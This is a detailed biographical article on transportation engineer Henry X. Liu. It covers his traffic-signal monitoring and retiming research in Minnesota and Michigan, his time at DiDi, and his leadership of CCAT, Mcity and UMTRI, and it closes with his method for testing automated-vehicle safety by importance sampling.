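# Henry X. Liu: the career of a transportation engineer

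## Training, early posts and traffic-signal research at Minnesota, 1993–2014

Henry X. Liu is a transportation engineer and the Bruce D. Greenshields Collegiate Professor of Engineering at the University of Michigan. He studies the timing of traffic lights, the use of data from connected vehicles, and ways of testing whether automated vehicles drive safely. According to his laboratory's University of Michigan page, *Henry Liu, Ph.D*, he also directs the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), the Mcity test facility and the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (CCAT), a federally funded research consortium. The pipeline engineer Henry Liu (1936–2009) was a different person.

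A few terms recur throughout Liu's career. A signalised intersection is a junction controlled by traffic lights. An arterial road is a major urban road that carries through traffic, usually with traffic lights. Many of these lights respond to loop detectors, which are wire coils in the pavement that detect vehicles above them and notify a controller in a roadside cabinet. Signal retiming means changing the length, order or offset of the green phases to suit current traffic. The offset is the lag between the start of green at one junction and at the next, and a well-chosen offset lets a group of cars reach each light while it is green.

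A connected vehicle sends data such as its position to other vehicles, road equipment or a service provider. An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of the driving. A vehicle can be one without being the other, and a car driven by a human can be connected. Liu's main signal research at Minnesota relied on the loops already in the road and needed neither kind of vehicle.

### Degrees and first posts

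Liu earned a bachelor's degree in automotive engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1993 and a doctorate in civil and environmental engineering from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2000. The University of Michigan page lists both degrees but not his thesis title or adviser.

From 2000 to 2003 Liu was a postdoctoral researcher at California PATH, a University of California programme for transport research. Biographies usually place this post at Berkeley, where PATH has its headquarters. *An Analytical Dynamic Traffic Assignment Model with Probabilistic Travel Times and Perceptions* (Liu, Ban and colleagues, 2002) also gives that affiliation. But *Enhancements of ATMIS Using Artificial Intelligence* (Liu and Recker, 2002) lists him at PATH's traffic-management test bed at the University of California, Irvine. At least part of his postdoctoral work was therefore based at Irvine.

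That work already included signals. Liu and Recker describe one project, a controller for a single intersection that would measure each car's delay directly. Advanced loop detectors would record the electrical "waveform" of a passing car and recognise the same car at a second loop downstream, showing how long the intersection had delayed it. The controller would then revise its timing every cycle. The team tested this in a traffic simulator, with promising preliminary results, but it needed better detectors than an ordinary intersection has.

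Liu was an assistant professor at Utah State University from 2003 to 2005 and then moved to the University of Minnesota, where he became an associate professor in 2011 and stayed until 2014. (The University of Minnesota's *Henry Liu*, a profile that mentions events of late 2011, still has the earlier title.)

Besides traffic signals, Liu studied how drivers choose routes. He and his colleagues used GPS records to study commuters' choices after a replacement opened for the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which had collapsed in 2007. The University of Michigan's *Traffic Behavioral Study on the Effects of the I-35W Bridge Collapse* describes estimates of "indifference bands", meaning roughly how much better another route must be before a driver switches. Of Liu's Minnesota studies, the one on queues at red lights led to a product.

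### What agencies could not see

When Liu began, evaluating a traffic signal was mostly manual work. Someone sat at the intersection, counted the cars that stopped and timed how long they waited, so the agency had data only for that brief period. According to the University of Minnesota profile, the Minnesota Department of Transportation had asked researchers for a way to evaluate signals with existing equipment, and Liu took up the request.

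In *Development of a Real-Time Arterial Performance Monitoring System*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2008) cite a 2004 estimate that retiming one intersection took 25 to 30 hours of an engineer's labour and cost roughly $2,500 to $5,500, more than half of it for data collection. Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, had over 400 signals, so retiming them all once would cost more than $1 million. The same 2004 source put the benefits of better timing at 40 times the cost or more. Agencies were missing out on these benefits partly because hand counts made it expensive to find out which signals needed attention.

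Measuring queues was also technically difficult because, on the main approaches to many intersections, the loop detector lies a few hundred feet before the stop line. While the queue is short, subtracting the number of cars that have left on green from the number that have crossed the loop gives its length. Once a car stops on top of the loop, the detector reads "occupied" and can't register the cars that join behind, so the count fails in congestion, when it would be most useful.

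### Recording every event

Liu's group responded by developing SMART-SIGNAL (Systematic Monitoring of Arterial Road Traffic Signals), the first part of which was a recorder. From February 2007 the group had industrial computers in the signal cabinets at 11 intersections on France Avenue, a congested arterial road in Hennepin County. Each computer checked the voltages from the detectors and the lights about once a millisecond and wrote a line to a file whenever one changed. A line from 19 April 2007 records that detector 2 switched off at 16:17:51.687 after being on for 0.312 seconds as a car drove over it. Another, three seconds later, records the end of a green phase that had lasted 84.594 seconds.

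Liu and colleagues credit the Texas Transportation Institute with the recorder's original design, which covered a single intersection. Liu's team extended it to a string of intersections with synchronised clocks. The recorder's level of detail mattered because monitoring systems of the time usually added up their counts over 30 seconds or several minutes, which erases the moments the queue estimate depends on. The system on France Avenue was not yet fully "real time", since a master computer collected the day's files from the other cabinets after midnight.

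### Inferring a queue from one detector

The second part was a method for estimating how far a queue extends beyond the loop detector. It uses occupancy, the share of a short interval during which a vehicle covers the detector, to find three moments in each signal cycle.

First, during red, the queue grows back to the loop and a car stops on it, so occupancy jumps to 100% and stays there. Second, after the light turns green, the cars start one after another, in a wave that travels back through the queue. When the wave reaches the loop, the car there moves off and the detector is free again. The rest of the queue follows in a tight stream that keeps occupancy fairly high. Third, after the last queued car has passed, traffic is usually sparser and occupancy falls. Liu and colleagues call this third moment the "break point". They looked for it in three-second intervals because the one-second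 record was too jagged to show the trend.

The break point carries the information about length. The last car has to wait for the starting wave to reach it and then has to drive to the loop, and both take longer the further back it stands. (Cars go on joining the back after the light turns green, so the queue is longest at the moment the wave catches up with its last car. That is the length the method estimates.)

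The equations are short. Ma (2008), in *A Real-Time Performance Measurement System for Arterial Traffic Signals*, a doctoral thesis that Liu supervised, sets them out in the same form. Let n be the number of cars in the queue at its longest, T the seconds from the first car's start to the break point, and t the seconds that the last car needs to reach the loop. On France Avenue, each queued car took up 30 feet and started 1.2 seconds after the one ahead, the loop lay 250 feet from the stop line, and cars accelerated at 3.6 feet per second squared. Then:

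T = 1.2 × (n − 1) + t

30n − 250 = ½ × 3.6 × t²

The first line adds the last car's wait to its drive. The second says that the distance it drives is the length of the queue minus the 250 feet in front of the loop. With two equations and two unknowns, T is enough to give n. (The second line assumes that the car is still accelerating when it gets to the loop. With these values that holds for queues up to about 730 feet; for longer ones the method has the car level off at 40 miles per hour.)

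In one cycle on 2 October 2007, a car stopped on the loop at 11:53:26. The light turned green at 11:53:58, and the first car moved after a one-second reaction time. The wave reached the loop about nine seconds later, and the break point came at 11:54:21, which makes T 22 seconds. Liu and colleagues estimated the queue at 11.9 cars, or 357 feet. Video showed 12 cars and 360 feet.

With T at exactly 22 seconds, the printed equation gives about 12.4 cars and 373 feet, rather than the reported 11.9 cars. The result is 11.9 if the last car waits for n starting intervals instead of n − 1, which means 14.3 seconds of waiting plus 7.7 seconds to cover 107 feet. The two versions differ by one interval of 1.2 seconds, so rounding in the clock times could also explain most of the discrepancy. Both results are within 4% of the video measurement.

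Around this length, an error of one second in finding the break point moves the estimate by roughly 13 feet, or nearly half a car.

### The test at 76th Street

The group checked the method against video from a county camera above the junction of 76th Street and France Avenue. The sample was 70 long queues on the southbound approach, filmed between 11 am and 1 pm on six weekdays in September and October 2007. On average, the method placed each of its three moments within two seconds of the time shown on the video.

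The estimates of maximum queue length were off by an average of 31.9 feet (7.5%), or 1.4 cars, and 78.6% of them fell within 10% of the observed length. This is good for a method that uses only one loop detector, and probably accurate enough to show an engineer which approach is congested.

The worst error, 30.1%, came on 9 October, when the method estimated a 720-foot queue at 503 feet. The video shows the last queued car passing the loop at 12:52:25, but the method put this at 12:52:09, treating an earlier lull in traffic as the end of the queue. Queue length alone does not explain the error, because the method had estimated another 720-foot queue at 703 feet a week before.

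It is less clear how far the result applies to other roads. All 70 queues formed on one approach around midday, and the values for spacing, starting interval and acceleration came from published handbooks or field experience, so another site might need different values. The method also depends on a visible drop in occupancy. There may be no break point if traffic behind the queue is as dense as the queue itself, or if the light turns red before the last car has reached the loop.

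The wiring on France Avenue also made the system count about 8% fewer vehicles than the video. The loops lay in separate lanes but shared one connection to the cabinet, so two cars side by side could register as one. Liu and colleagues found that this did little harm to their estimates. That makes sense for long queues, because the calculation uses the time of the break point and no vehicle count. The undercount should matter more for short queues, where the method does count cars. The group expected better results from loops with a separate connection for each lane.

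### Travel times, and a first use

The group also used queue lengths to estimate how long a trip along the whole road would take. It simulated an imaginary car, a "virtual probe", travelling through the recorded data. At each one-second step, the program used the queue ahead, the state of the light and the car's speed to calculate whether the car should speed up, slow down or keep the same speed. The simulation also gave the number of stops.

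If the imaginary car runs a few seconds ahead of a real one and both then meet the same red light, the imaginary car waits and much of the gap disappears. Errors therefore do not simply accumulate from junction to junction.

In May 2007 Hennepin County retimed the signals on France Avenue, which gave the group a chance to try the system out. It compared afternoon traffic between 3 and 5 pm on ten weekdays before the change with ten weekdays in June. For northbound trips between 80th and 70th Streets:

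| Average per trip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 226.0 s | 217.8 s |
| Delay | 74.0 s | 65.8 s |
| Number of stops | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Time at a standstill | 54.5 s | 56.9 s |

Drivers stopped less often but for longer each time, a change that an average travel time would have hidden. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the offsets at some intersections still needed work. The comparison is weaker evidence of the retiming's effect. The figures describe imaginary cars, although the path of a real test car matched closely on the two days for which the group shows one. The study also had no unchanged road for comparison, so some of the gain could reflect a difference between April and June traffic.

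### SMART Signal Technologies and Highway 13

In November 2011 the University of Minnesota (2011) announced a start-up in St. Paul, SMART Signal Technologies, to sell the system to cities, counties and states. Ken Shain was its president and chief executive, and the announcement named Liu as co-inventor of the system. The selling point was low cost, since a town could keep its existing signal equipment. By then the group had tested the system on three arterial roads in Minnesota, and it was also in use in Pasadena, California.

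The hardware also became simpler. For Highway 13 in Burnsville, south of Minneapolis, the researchers built compact add-on recorders to fit the two common types of signal cabinet and installed the system at 13 intersections, according to the University of Minnesota's *Research Implementation of the SMART-Signal System on TH13*. The state transportation department later installed it at more than 100 intersections on busy highways around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Steve Misgen, the department's metropolitan traffic engineer, said in the University of Minnesota's *Getting the green light* that the department planned to retime each corridor every three years and that the data would help it judge whether that was necessary. Perhaps only the morning peak needed new timings, or the whole job could wait another year or two.

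Until then, the system measured signals and engineers did the adjusting. Liu and Zheng (2014), in *Automatic Generation of Traffic Signal Timing Plan*, tried to automate part of the adjusting because most US signals got new timings only every two to five years, while delay under an outdated plan grew by 3 to 5% a year. They wrote algorithms that used the recorded events to find poor offsets and badly divided green time, and to suggest corrections.

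A test on Highway 13 cut vehicle delay by 5%, and the gain could reach double digits on worse roads, according to *Making SMART Signals even smarter*, a post on Minnesota's transportation research blog. Five per cent is modest, about what one or two years of neglect would add. The result also comes from the developers' own project, and Liu and Zheng's before-and-after figures for delay came from SMART-SIGNAL itself. They disclosed that Liu and the University of Minnesota both held equity and royalty interests in the company, and that the university managed these interests under its conflict-of-interest rules. An independent measurement would carry more weight, though none of this makes the figure wrong. The cheaper data may be the larger benefit. Retiming one signal usually costs $3,500, according to the same post, and Liu argued there that agencies could now retime a signal when its performance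 called for it instead of following a fixed schedule.

The system could not adjust the lights by itself in real time. That would have required more vehicle sensors at the intersections. Liu moved to Michigan in 2014, where he turned to data on vehicle trajectories, which can be collected without sensors in the road.

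## Michigan, DiDi and traffic signals timed from vehicle data, from 2014

Liu joined the University of Michigan in 2014 as a professor of civil and environmental engineering. According to a biography by his research group, the Michigan Traffic Lab, he was also a research professor at the university's Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI).

The trajectory data Liu worked with there records a vehicle's time-stamped positions along its trip. It covers junctions that have no detectors, and it shows how often a driver stopped and for how long. But most cars are missing from it. The penetration rate, the share of vehicles on a road whose trajectories are visible, is often below 10%.

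Zheng and Liu (2017) tried to estimate total traffic from such a sample in *Estimating traffic volumes for signalized intersections using connected vehicle data*. Suppose a connected car reaches a single-lane approach 30 seconds into the red and stops sixth in line. If the queue was empty when the light turned red, five cars that sent no data arrived in those 30 seconds, a rate of 600 an hour. A connected car that passes without stopping also helps, because it shows that no queue was in its way.

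One car may not be representative, so Zheng and Liu combined data from many. They treated vehicle arrivals as random, with an average rate that varies over time, and looked for the rates that made the observed trips most probable. They tested the method on data from taxis and from Safety Pilot, a connected-vehicle trial in Ann Arbor.

### Two years at DiDi

From July 2017 to August 2019, Liu took leave from Michigan to serve as chief scientist on smart transportation at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. DiDi had far more vehicle trajectories than any university trial. In a company article on BestHub, Zhang Wensong, DiDi's head of smart transportation, put the number of orders at 25 million a day, from which the company could derive average speeds, stops and queue lengths.

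Accounts of Liu's position differ. His Mobility Transformation Lab says he led and managed the Smart Transportation Business Unit, while according to CCAT's profile he established and led an "Urban Transportation Business Unit". These may be two names for the same unit. Didi Tech's *Big Data-Driven Smart Transportation Lecture by Didi and High Education Community* lists him as vice-president and chief scientist. Since Zhang also appears as head of smart transportation, Liu may have run the unit for only part of his stay, or under Zhang.

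DiDi also did some of its traffic work before Liu joined the company. UCLG ASPAC's *Jinan* dates its joint project with that city's traffic police to 2016. In December 2017 the partners and Shandong University launched JTBrain, a traffic-management system with self-adjusting lights that covered 36 streets and 450 crossroads. China Daily identified Liu, by his Chinese name Liu Xianghong, as the chief scientist who presented it as a platform for decision-making. The South China Morning Post's *China's biggest ride-hailing platform Didi now wants to help cities* reported that DiDi was also in talks with Brazil and Australia.

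According to an early report in Traffic Technology Today, DiDi's "smart" signals were in use at more than 1,200 intersections, and average delays had fallen by 10 to 20%. By October 2019, the signals were at more than 2,000 intersections in more than 20 cities, according to EqualOcean's *DiDi to Open its Big Data to Support Transportation Research*, which gave the same range for the fall in congestion. These are broad figures for a company's own product, and an average over 20 cities can't show how much of the change the signals caused.

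In December 2019 the University of Michigan received a patent, *Traffic signal control using vehicle trajectory data*, for a method by Liu and Zheng (2019). Biographical accounts name DiDi and General Motors as licensees of the university's signal technology. Xingmin Wang, a researcher in Liu's group, confirms the General Motors licence in *OSaaS*, a page about the system the group developed next. The evidence for the DiDi licence is weaker, because the accounts cite the 2019 patent, which identifies the inventors and owner but does not prove a licence.

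### From a few cars to a timing plan

OSaaS (Optimizing Signals as a Service) predicts how traffic will respond if the signal timing changes, which cannot be learned from an estimate of traffic volume alone. Wang, Jerome and colleagues (2024), with Liu as last author, describe the system in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data*, published in *Nature Communications*. They designed it for fixed-time signals, which repeat a preset pattern for each part of the day and usually have no detectors.

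The repetition makes up for the missing cars. In one example from the paper, the signal has a 90-second cycle, so the hours from 10 am to 3 pm on 15 weekdays contain 3,000 cycles. The program shifts each trip by a whole number of cycles so that all the trips fall within a single cycle. If ten cars arrived per cycle and 7% of them were visible, one cycle would often contain no visible cars, but the combined cycle would contain about 2,100.

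The program reduces each trip to the time the car would have reached the junction without any hindrance, the place where it stopped, and the time it left. The difference between the two times is its delay. A queue model then has to reproduce the delays:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + A(t) − B(t)

Here X(t) is the number of cars waiting at the end of time step t. A(t) is 1 if a car arrives in that step and 0 otherwise, and B(t) is 1 if a car leaves and 0 otherwise. One car leaves in every green step if there is one to leave, and none leave on red.

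Take a single lane that can release 1,800 cars an hour, or one every two-second step. The light is red for four steps and green for five, the queue starts empty, and cars arrive in steps 1, 3, 6 and 8:

| Step | Light | Arrives, A | Leaves, B | Queue, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Red | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Red | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Green | 0 | 1 | 1 |
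| 6 | Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Green | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cars leave in steps 5, 6, 7 and 8, so they wait four, three, one and zero steps, for a total of eight steps and an average of two, or four seconds per car. The queue column also adds up to eight, so the model divides the summed queue by the number of arrivals instead of following individual cars, a shortcut known as Little's law.

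Real arrivals are random, so OSaaS puts a probability in the arrival column and calculates the chance of every possible queue length. Setting these probabilities requires knowing how many cars aren't visible. Suppose 42 visible cars arrived in the same second of the cycle over 3,000 cycles. At a penetration rate of 7%, they stand for 600 cars, so the chance of an arrival in that second is 20%. At 14%, they stand for 300, and the chance is 10%.

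A higher assumed penetration rate therefore gives the model fewer hidden cars, shorter queues and less delay. The program searches for the rate at which the model's average delay matches that of the visible cars.

Once the arrivals are set in the model, engineers can change the signal timing and see the predicted effect. OSaaS scores a plan by its total delay and number of stops, and in the published examples one stop counts as much as ten seconds of delay. At an isolated junction, it makes small changes to the cycle length or the division of green time that improve the score. Along a corridor, it adjusts the offsets one at a time, going through them repeatedly until the gains become negligible. On Adams Road in Birmingham, Michigan, it predicted that increasing the offset between the first two signals by 36 seconds would cut their midday delay by about 16% and their stops by about 27%.

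Wang and colleagues checked the model by comparing its queues on northbound Adams Road with those in the combined trajectories. The two overlapped by about 70% on average, which they consider good. But they had calibrated the model with the same trajectories, so the check mainly shows that a very simple queue model can reproduce the data, and is weaker evidence of how well it represents the cars that nobody observed.

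### The Birmingham test

The field test covered all 34 signals in Birmingham, more than three-quarters of which had not been retimed for over two years. General Motors supplied data from about 25,000 trips a day, with vehicle positions recorded roughly every three seconds and accurate to within three to five metres. Wang and colleagues estimated that around 7% of vehicles were supplying data.

Nine of the 34 signals received new timings. OSaaS had found problems with the cycle or green time at two isolated intersections, and poor coordination on two of the city's three corridors, Adams Road and Old Woodward Avenue. The new plans retimed the two intersections and changed the offsets of three signals on Adams Road and four on Old Woodward Avenue. Staff of the Road Commission for Oakland County, which manages the signals, entered the plans by hand on 31 March and 1 April 2022.

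The team then compared weekday traffic from 7 to 25 March with weekday traffic from 4 to 22 April. The figures are averages for a visible car passing one signal on the corridor:

| Corridor and period | Delay before | Delay after | Change in delay | Change in stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 7–10 am | 13.9 s | 10.9 s | −22.1% | −28.7% |
| Adams, 10 am–3 pm | 11.9 s | 10.6 s | −11.3% | −21.1% |
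| Adams, 3–7 pm | 16.0 s | 14.6 s | −9.1% | −10.6% |
| **Adams, overall** | 13.9 s | 12.2 s | −12.2% | −18.5% |
| Old Woodward, 7–10 am | 19.0 s | 16.1 s | −15.7% | −6.1% |
| Old Woodward, 10 am–3 pm | 17.7 s | 17.9 s | +0.9% | −8.5% |
| Old Woodward, 3–7 pm | 18.6 s | 18.1 s | −2.5% | −14.6% |
| **Old Woodward, overall** | 18.3 s | 17.6 s | −3.8% | −10.8% |

The paper's headline result, a reduction of up to 20% in delay and up to 30% in stops, matches the morning peak on Adams Road, the best case in the table. Averaged over the whole day, drivers there saved 1.7 seconds per signal, or about ten seconds along all six signals, and drivers on Old Woodward Avenue saved 0.7 seconds per signal. That is still worthwhile for a change that needs no new equipment. As on France Avenue, the comparison includes no road where the signal timing stayed the same, so seasonal differences could explain part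 of the gain.

The University of Michigan's press coverage, *Optimized traffic signal timing approach cuts delays 20%, real-world test shows* (2024), is less careful: it gives a 20 to 30% decrease in stops without the "up to", and calls the test an 18-month pilot, though the published comparison covers three weeks before and three weeks after the change.

The method also depends on repeating traffic patterns and assumes that demand is steady within each part of the day and, on average, below what the green time can serve. Wang and colleagues point out that individual cycles can still overflow and that the model allows for cars left over from the previous green. For badly congested junctions, they suggest adding real-time adjustments but acknowledge that real-time estimates may be inaccurate until more vehicles are connected.

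The method also relies on the visible cars being a random sample, but in Birmingham all of them were General Motors vehicles. It can handle some unevenness because it estimates a separate penetration rate for each direction through a junction, while keeping the rates fairly close together. It would not detect a bias within one direction, for example if General Motors cars tended to arrive at a different point in the signal cycle from other cars.

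Employees of General Motors, which helped fund the research, and of the road commission co-wrote the paper. The team published processed data, but privacy law prevents it from releasing the raw trajectories. The test could not have taken place without the company and the agency, but outsiders have yet to repeat it with their own measurements.

### Against a conventional retiming

A later trial in Pontiac, also in Oakland County, was a harder test because it compared the method with an ordinary retiming, at seven signals on Telegraph Road. *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data* (Jerome, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report to Michigan's transportation department with Liu as corresponding author, describes the trial. A consultant had retimed the signals from traffic counts in November 2023, with final adjustments in February 2024. The Michigan team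 made its own plan from data that predated the consultant's work, and the road commission installed it in March 2025.

Across all directions, including side streets and left turns, the Michigan plan cut average delay by 17.4% from its October 2023 level and stops by 20.4%, compared with 13.7% and 14.9% for the consultant's plan. Much of the advantage came at midday, when the consultant had lengthened the signal cycle from 100 to 120 seconds. The Michigan plan kept it at 100, based on the team's model, so the signals on Telegraph Road stayed coordinated with those on Huron Street. Delay in one direction on Huron Street fell by almost 40 seconds per car. In Birmingham the team had left side streets out of its evaluation, reasoning that new offsets would not affect them, but the Huron Street result suggests that they can. The consultant's plan did better in the evening peak.

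A second round of adjustments in July 2025, meant to improve the plan, seems to have made it worse. The overall reduction in delay fell to 16.3%. For through traffic on Telegraph Road, the reduction fell from 17.2% to 11.9%, below the consultant's 14.5%. This result is uncertain because roadworks had left only about a week of usable data, but the report's summary gives only the better figures from the first round. Jerome and colleagues caution that one study isn't enough to show which method is better, and they acknowledge the long gap between their before and after periods.

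They put the cost at $2,754 per signal, against $4,210 for the conventional method. The estimate assumes that 45 signals share the $14,520.75 cost of three months of trajectory data for the whole county. If only the seven signals in the trial shared it, the data would cost about $2,070 per signal and the saving would disappear.

### The Oakland County project

In autumn 2025 the university and the road commission announced a $1.4 million project with money from the US Department of Transportation's SMART programme (Strengthening Mobility and Revolutionizing Transportation), which is unrelated to SMART-SIGNAL. According to the University of Michigan's *Faster commutes in Oakland County* (2025), the team scanned more than 1,400 intersections to find the 30 to 40 that would benefit most. It had retimed 13 by then and expected to reach as many as 40 within six months.

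Four signals on 8 Mile Road in Farmington Hills had 30% less delay and 40% fewer stops after the team retimed them. At nine retimed signals on 12 Mile Road in Royal Oak, delay and stops each fell by 20%. These gains are larger than Birmingham's overall figures, but the announcement doesn't break them down by time of day, so they can't be judged as the Birmingham results can. The team also chose these signals because they had the most room for improvement, so the county's other signals would probably improve less.

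The system produces new signal timings every few weeks, although ClickOnDetroit's *University of Michigan researchers use vehicle GPS data to cut traffic delays* (2025) described it as adjusting signals "in real time". Craig Bryson of the road commission said in Michigan Public's *New AI technology cuts traffic wait time at metro Detroit intersections* (2025) that staff still had to enter the timings at the intersections, though he expected remote reprogramming eventually. He said the agency had previously been lucky to retime a signal every five to ten years.

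The university estimates the price at $2,500 per intersection per year, compared with up to $4,500 for a conventional retiming. An agency that retimes its signals every five years would pay $12,500 per intersection over that period instead of up to $4,500, but would get much more frequent updates. An adaptive signal, which does respond in real time, can cost $50,000 to install.

Liu and Zachary Jerome co-founded Connected Traffic Intelligence to sell the system. The company has licensed the technology, and both men and the university have a financial interest in it. The university and General Motors jointly own a patent on the method, granted in July 2025. Kiss FM Detroit's *University of Michigan traffic system cuts Oakland County stops* (2025) mentioned an application for a second stage of federal funding and described the cost of data as an obstacle. WRIF's *Metro Detroit tests AI traffic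 system that cuts delays* (2025) reported a plan to test the system at 4,000 intersections in southeast Michigan.

Varnum, the company's law firm, published an update in May 2026. *Featured MiSpringboard Client* (2026) repeats the 2025 results from Farmington Hills but gives no new figures for delay or stops and no count of how many of the planned 40 signals the team had finished.

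## Directing CCAT, Mcity and UMTRI, and testing automated vehicles, from 2016

Alongside his work on traffic signals, Liu developed a way to measure how safely an automated vehicle drives. Organisations he directed provided part of the money and the main test track. He directed CCAT from its start in 2016, Mcity from 2022 and UMTRI from 2025.

### CCAT

CCAT studies how the Midwest can adopt connected and automated vehicles. Its subjects include road and junction design, traffic control, transport policy and public acceptance. Its members also create courses for engineers and technicians. CCAT is one of ten regional centres that the US Department of Transportation pays universities to run.

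Gardner Business Media's *U-M to Lead DOT Midwest Center for Automated Vehicles* reported a federal grant of $2.5 million and named Liu as the centre's head. That was probably a first instalment, since Lynch's *$15 million for connected and automated transportation, renewing U-M-led Midwest hub* (2023) puts the funding at $15.76 million over the first six years. Lynch dates the centre's announcement to 2016, and six years of funding before a renewal in February 2023 would fit a start around the end of 2016.

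Michigan's original partners were Purdue University, the University of Illinois, the University of Akron, Central State University in Ohio and Washtenaw Community College. The renewal brought $15 million over five years and added Northwestern University and the universities of Minnesota and Wisconsin. Annual funding rose from about $2.6 million to $3 million, but nine institutions shared it instead of six.

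### Mcity

Mcity began in 2013 as the Mobility Transformation Center, and its 32-acre mock city opened in 2015. The university and Michigan's transportation department put about $10 million into the site, according to I-Connect007's *U-M opens Mcity Test Environment for Connected and Driverless Vehicles*. Industry paid for its operation and funded research. Michigan Engineering's *Roadway safety research and automated vehicle testing join forces at U-Michigan* (2025) reports that 15 leading members, including General Motors, Ford and Toyota, initially pledged $1 million each over three years, and 31 smaller members pledged $150,000 each.

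Liu succeeded the mechanical engineer Huei Peng as director of Mcity on 1 January 2022. The partnership moved from the university's research office to the College of Engineering on the same day, as Mcity (2021) had announced. In Michigan Engineering's *Q&A with Henry Liu, Mcity’s new director* (2022), Liu said his first priority was to keep Mcity a place where competing companies could work out common rules, such as safety standards. He also planned a data centre for member companies that would draw on projects such as one that had equipped 21 Ann Arbor intersections to record traffic and send safety data to connected vehicles.

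The largest change under Liu was in Mcity's sources of funding. In a letter as Mcity director, Liu reported more than $50 million in federal research funding over three years, compared with $25 million of research funded from membership fees over ten years. Mcity had 68 member companies in 2015–18, 52 in 2018–21, 26 in 2021–24 and 15 by December 2024. The decline started before Liu took over. Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, told Automotive News in 2025 that companies were pulling back from exploratory and early-stage research.

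One of the federal awards, $5.1 million from the National Science Foundation in September 2022, paid for Mcity to add a digital system to its physical track in Ann Arbor so that researchers at universities without a track could run tests there remotely. Mcity also released a free, open-source "digital twin", a software copy of the site that anyone can use to test driving software without a car. Liu now describes Mcity as a "makerspace" for transport technology, and in 2026 it widened its work to drones. Mcity said the new members were paying partly in services instead of cash.

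### UMTRI, and who directs Mcity

UMTRI is much older, dating back to 1965, when Ford, General Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association founded its predecessor with $10 million as US road deaths were rising quickly. Its researchers worked on crash-test dummies, seat belts, child seats and airbags, and later ran Safety Pilot, the connected-vehicle trial whose data Liu had used for his traffic estimates. That trial began in 2012 as a $30 million project with the US Department of Transportation. UMTRI's leaders had also designed the Mcity track.

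Liu succeeded James Sayer as UMTRI's director on 1 March 2025, the same day the institute absorbed Mcity. Michigan Engineering's *Henry Liu to lead expanded UMTRI that includes Mcity* presented the merger as a way to combine UMTRI's knowledge of drivers and injuries with Mcity's track and technology. Liu argued for the merger on the grounds that cars already have so many safety features that only automation can now cut deaths significantly. He added that automation would raise new questions about protecting passengers, such as whether they should still face forward.

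Liu almost certainly now directs Mcity too, with McGuire as managing director, although accounts disagree. In June 2025, three months after the merger, Mcity (2025) called him its "former" director, and a biography from the University of California, Davis also puts the post in the past. Neither names a successor. Mcity (2026) gave him the title again in February 2026, and Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) called him director of both organisations that July. UMTRI's *Leadership* and Mcity's own list of leaders agree. He may have given up the title for a time in 2025, or the June notice may have been wrong.

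### Why road miles give so little evidence

Michigan's drivers had about three crashes per million miles between 2016 and 2021. An equally safe automated car could easily have one crash or five in a million miles, just by luck. Serious crashes are rarer still, so a convincing comparison may take hundreds of millions of miles. Ordinary simulation has the same problem, because nearly all the simulated miles are uneventful too.

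Liu and Shuo Feng, a former UMTRI researcher now at Tsinghua University, call this the "curse of rarity", which is also the title of their 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. By then the group had been working on a solution for several years. The basic method comes from a 2021 paper in the same journal, with Feng as first author. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

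The method starts with simulated traffic in which other drivers behave as people normally do. At each moment, for each manoeuvre that every nearby car could make, the program estimates how likely a human driver would be to do it and how likely it would be to cause a crash with the car under test. It multiplies the two probabilities and adds up the results for each car.

Suppose one neighbouring car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and half of such cut-ins would cause a crash. The product is 0.00005. Another car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash 1% of the time, for a product of 0.00001. If these are the only dangerous manoeuvres available, the program picks the first car and makes it more likely to cut in, while the other cars drive normally.

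The tester doesn't know how the car under test makes its decisions, so the program uses a model of a human driver to guess the chance of a crash. The guess will sometimes be wrong. For this reason the chosen car's behaviour is a blend of normal driving and the dangerous manoeuvres, which keeps other events possible. (The formula printed in the 2026 paper leaves out the normal driving and multiplies the rest by 3,000, which can't give a valid probability. The description in the text is presumably the right one.)

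### Recovering the true crash rate

A test full of dangerous drivers produces far more crashes than normal traffic does, so the program has to correct the count. In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously once in every 100,000 trips in normal traffic, and the automated car crashes in one out of five of those cut-ins. It therefore crashes once in every 500,000 trips, and seeing 20 crashes would take about ten million trips.

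If the simulator instead produces the cut-in once in 100 trips, 1,000 times the real rate, 10,000 trips will include about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash, so the 20 add up to 0.02. Dividing that by 10,000 trips again gives one crash in 500,000 trips, with a thousandth of the driving.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general form:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of W × A over all n trips

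W = P/q

A is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of that trip's events in normal traffic, and q is their probability in the altered traffic. If the program alters several moments in one trip, the weights multiply. For example, if a crash needed two events, one made 1,000 times as likely as in normal traffic and the other 50 times as likely, it would count as 1/50,000 of a crash.

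The group followed this with a 2023 paper, featured on the cover of *Nature* and again with Feng as first author, in which a neural network learned which dangerous manoeuvres to make. Learning from ordinary traffic data is slow because little of it involves danger, so the researchers removed the long stretches of expected behaviour and trained the network on the remaining critical moments.

They then tested a real automated car in virtual traffic on two tracks, Mcity's streets and a highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in nearby Ypsilanti. Because the other cars were virtual, they could drive badly without hurting anyone. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reported a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, but its headline gave a factor of 1,000. The college's 2026 article gives 99.9%, which matches the headline.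 A test of 100 million miles would shrink to 10,000 miles at 99.99% or 100,000 at 99.9%, and a research group can manage either.

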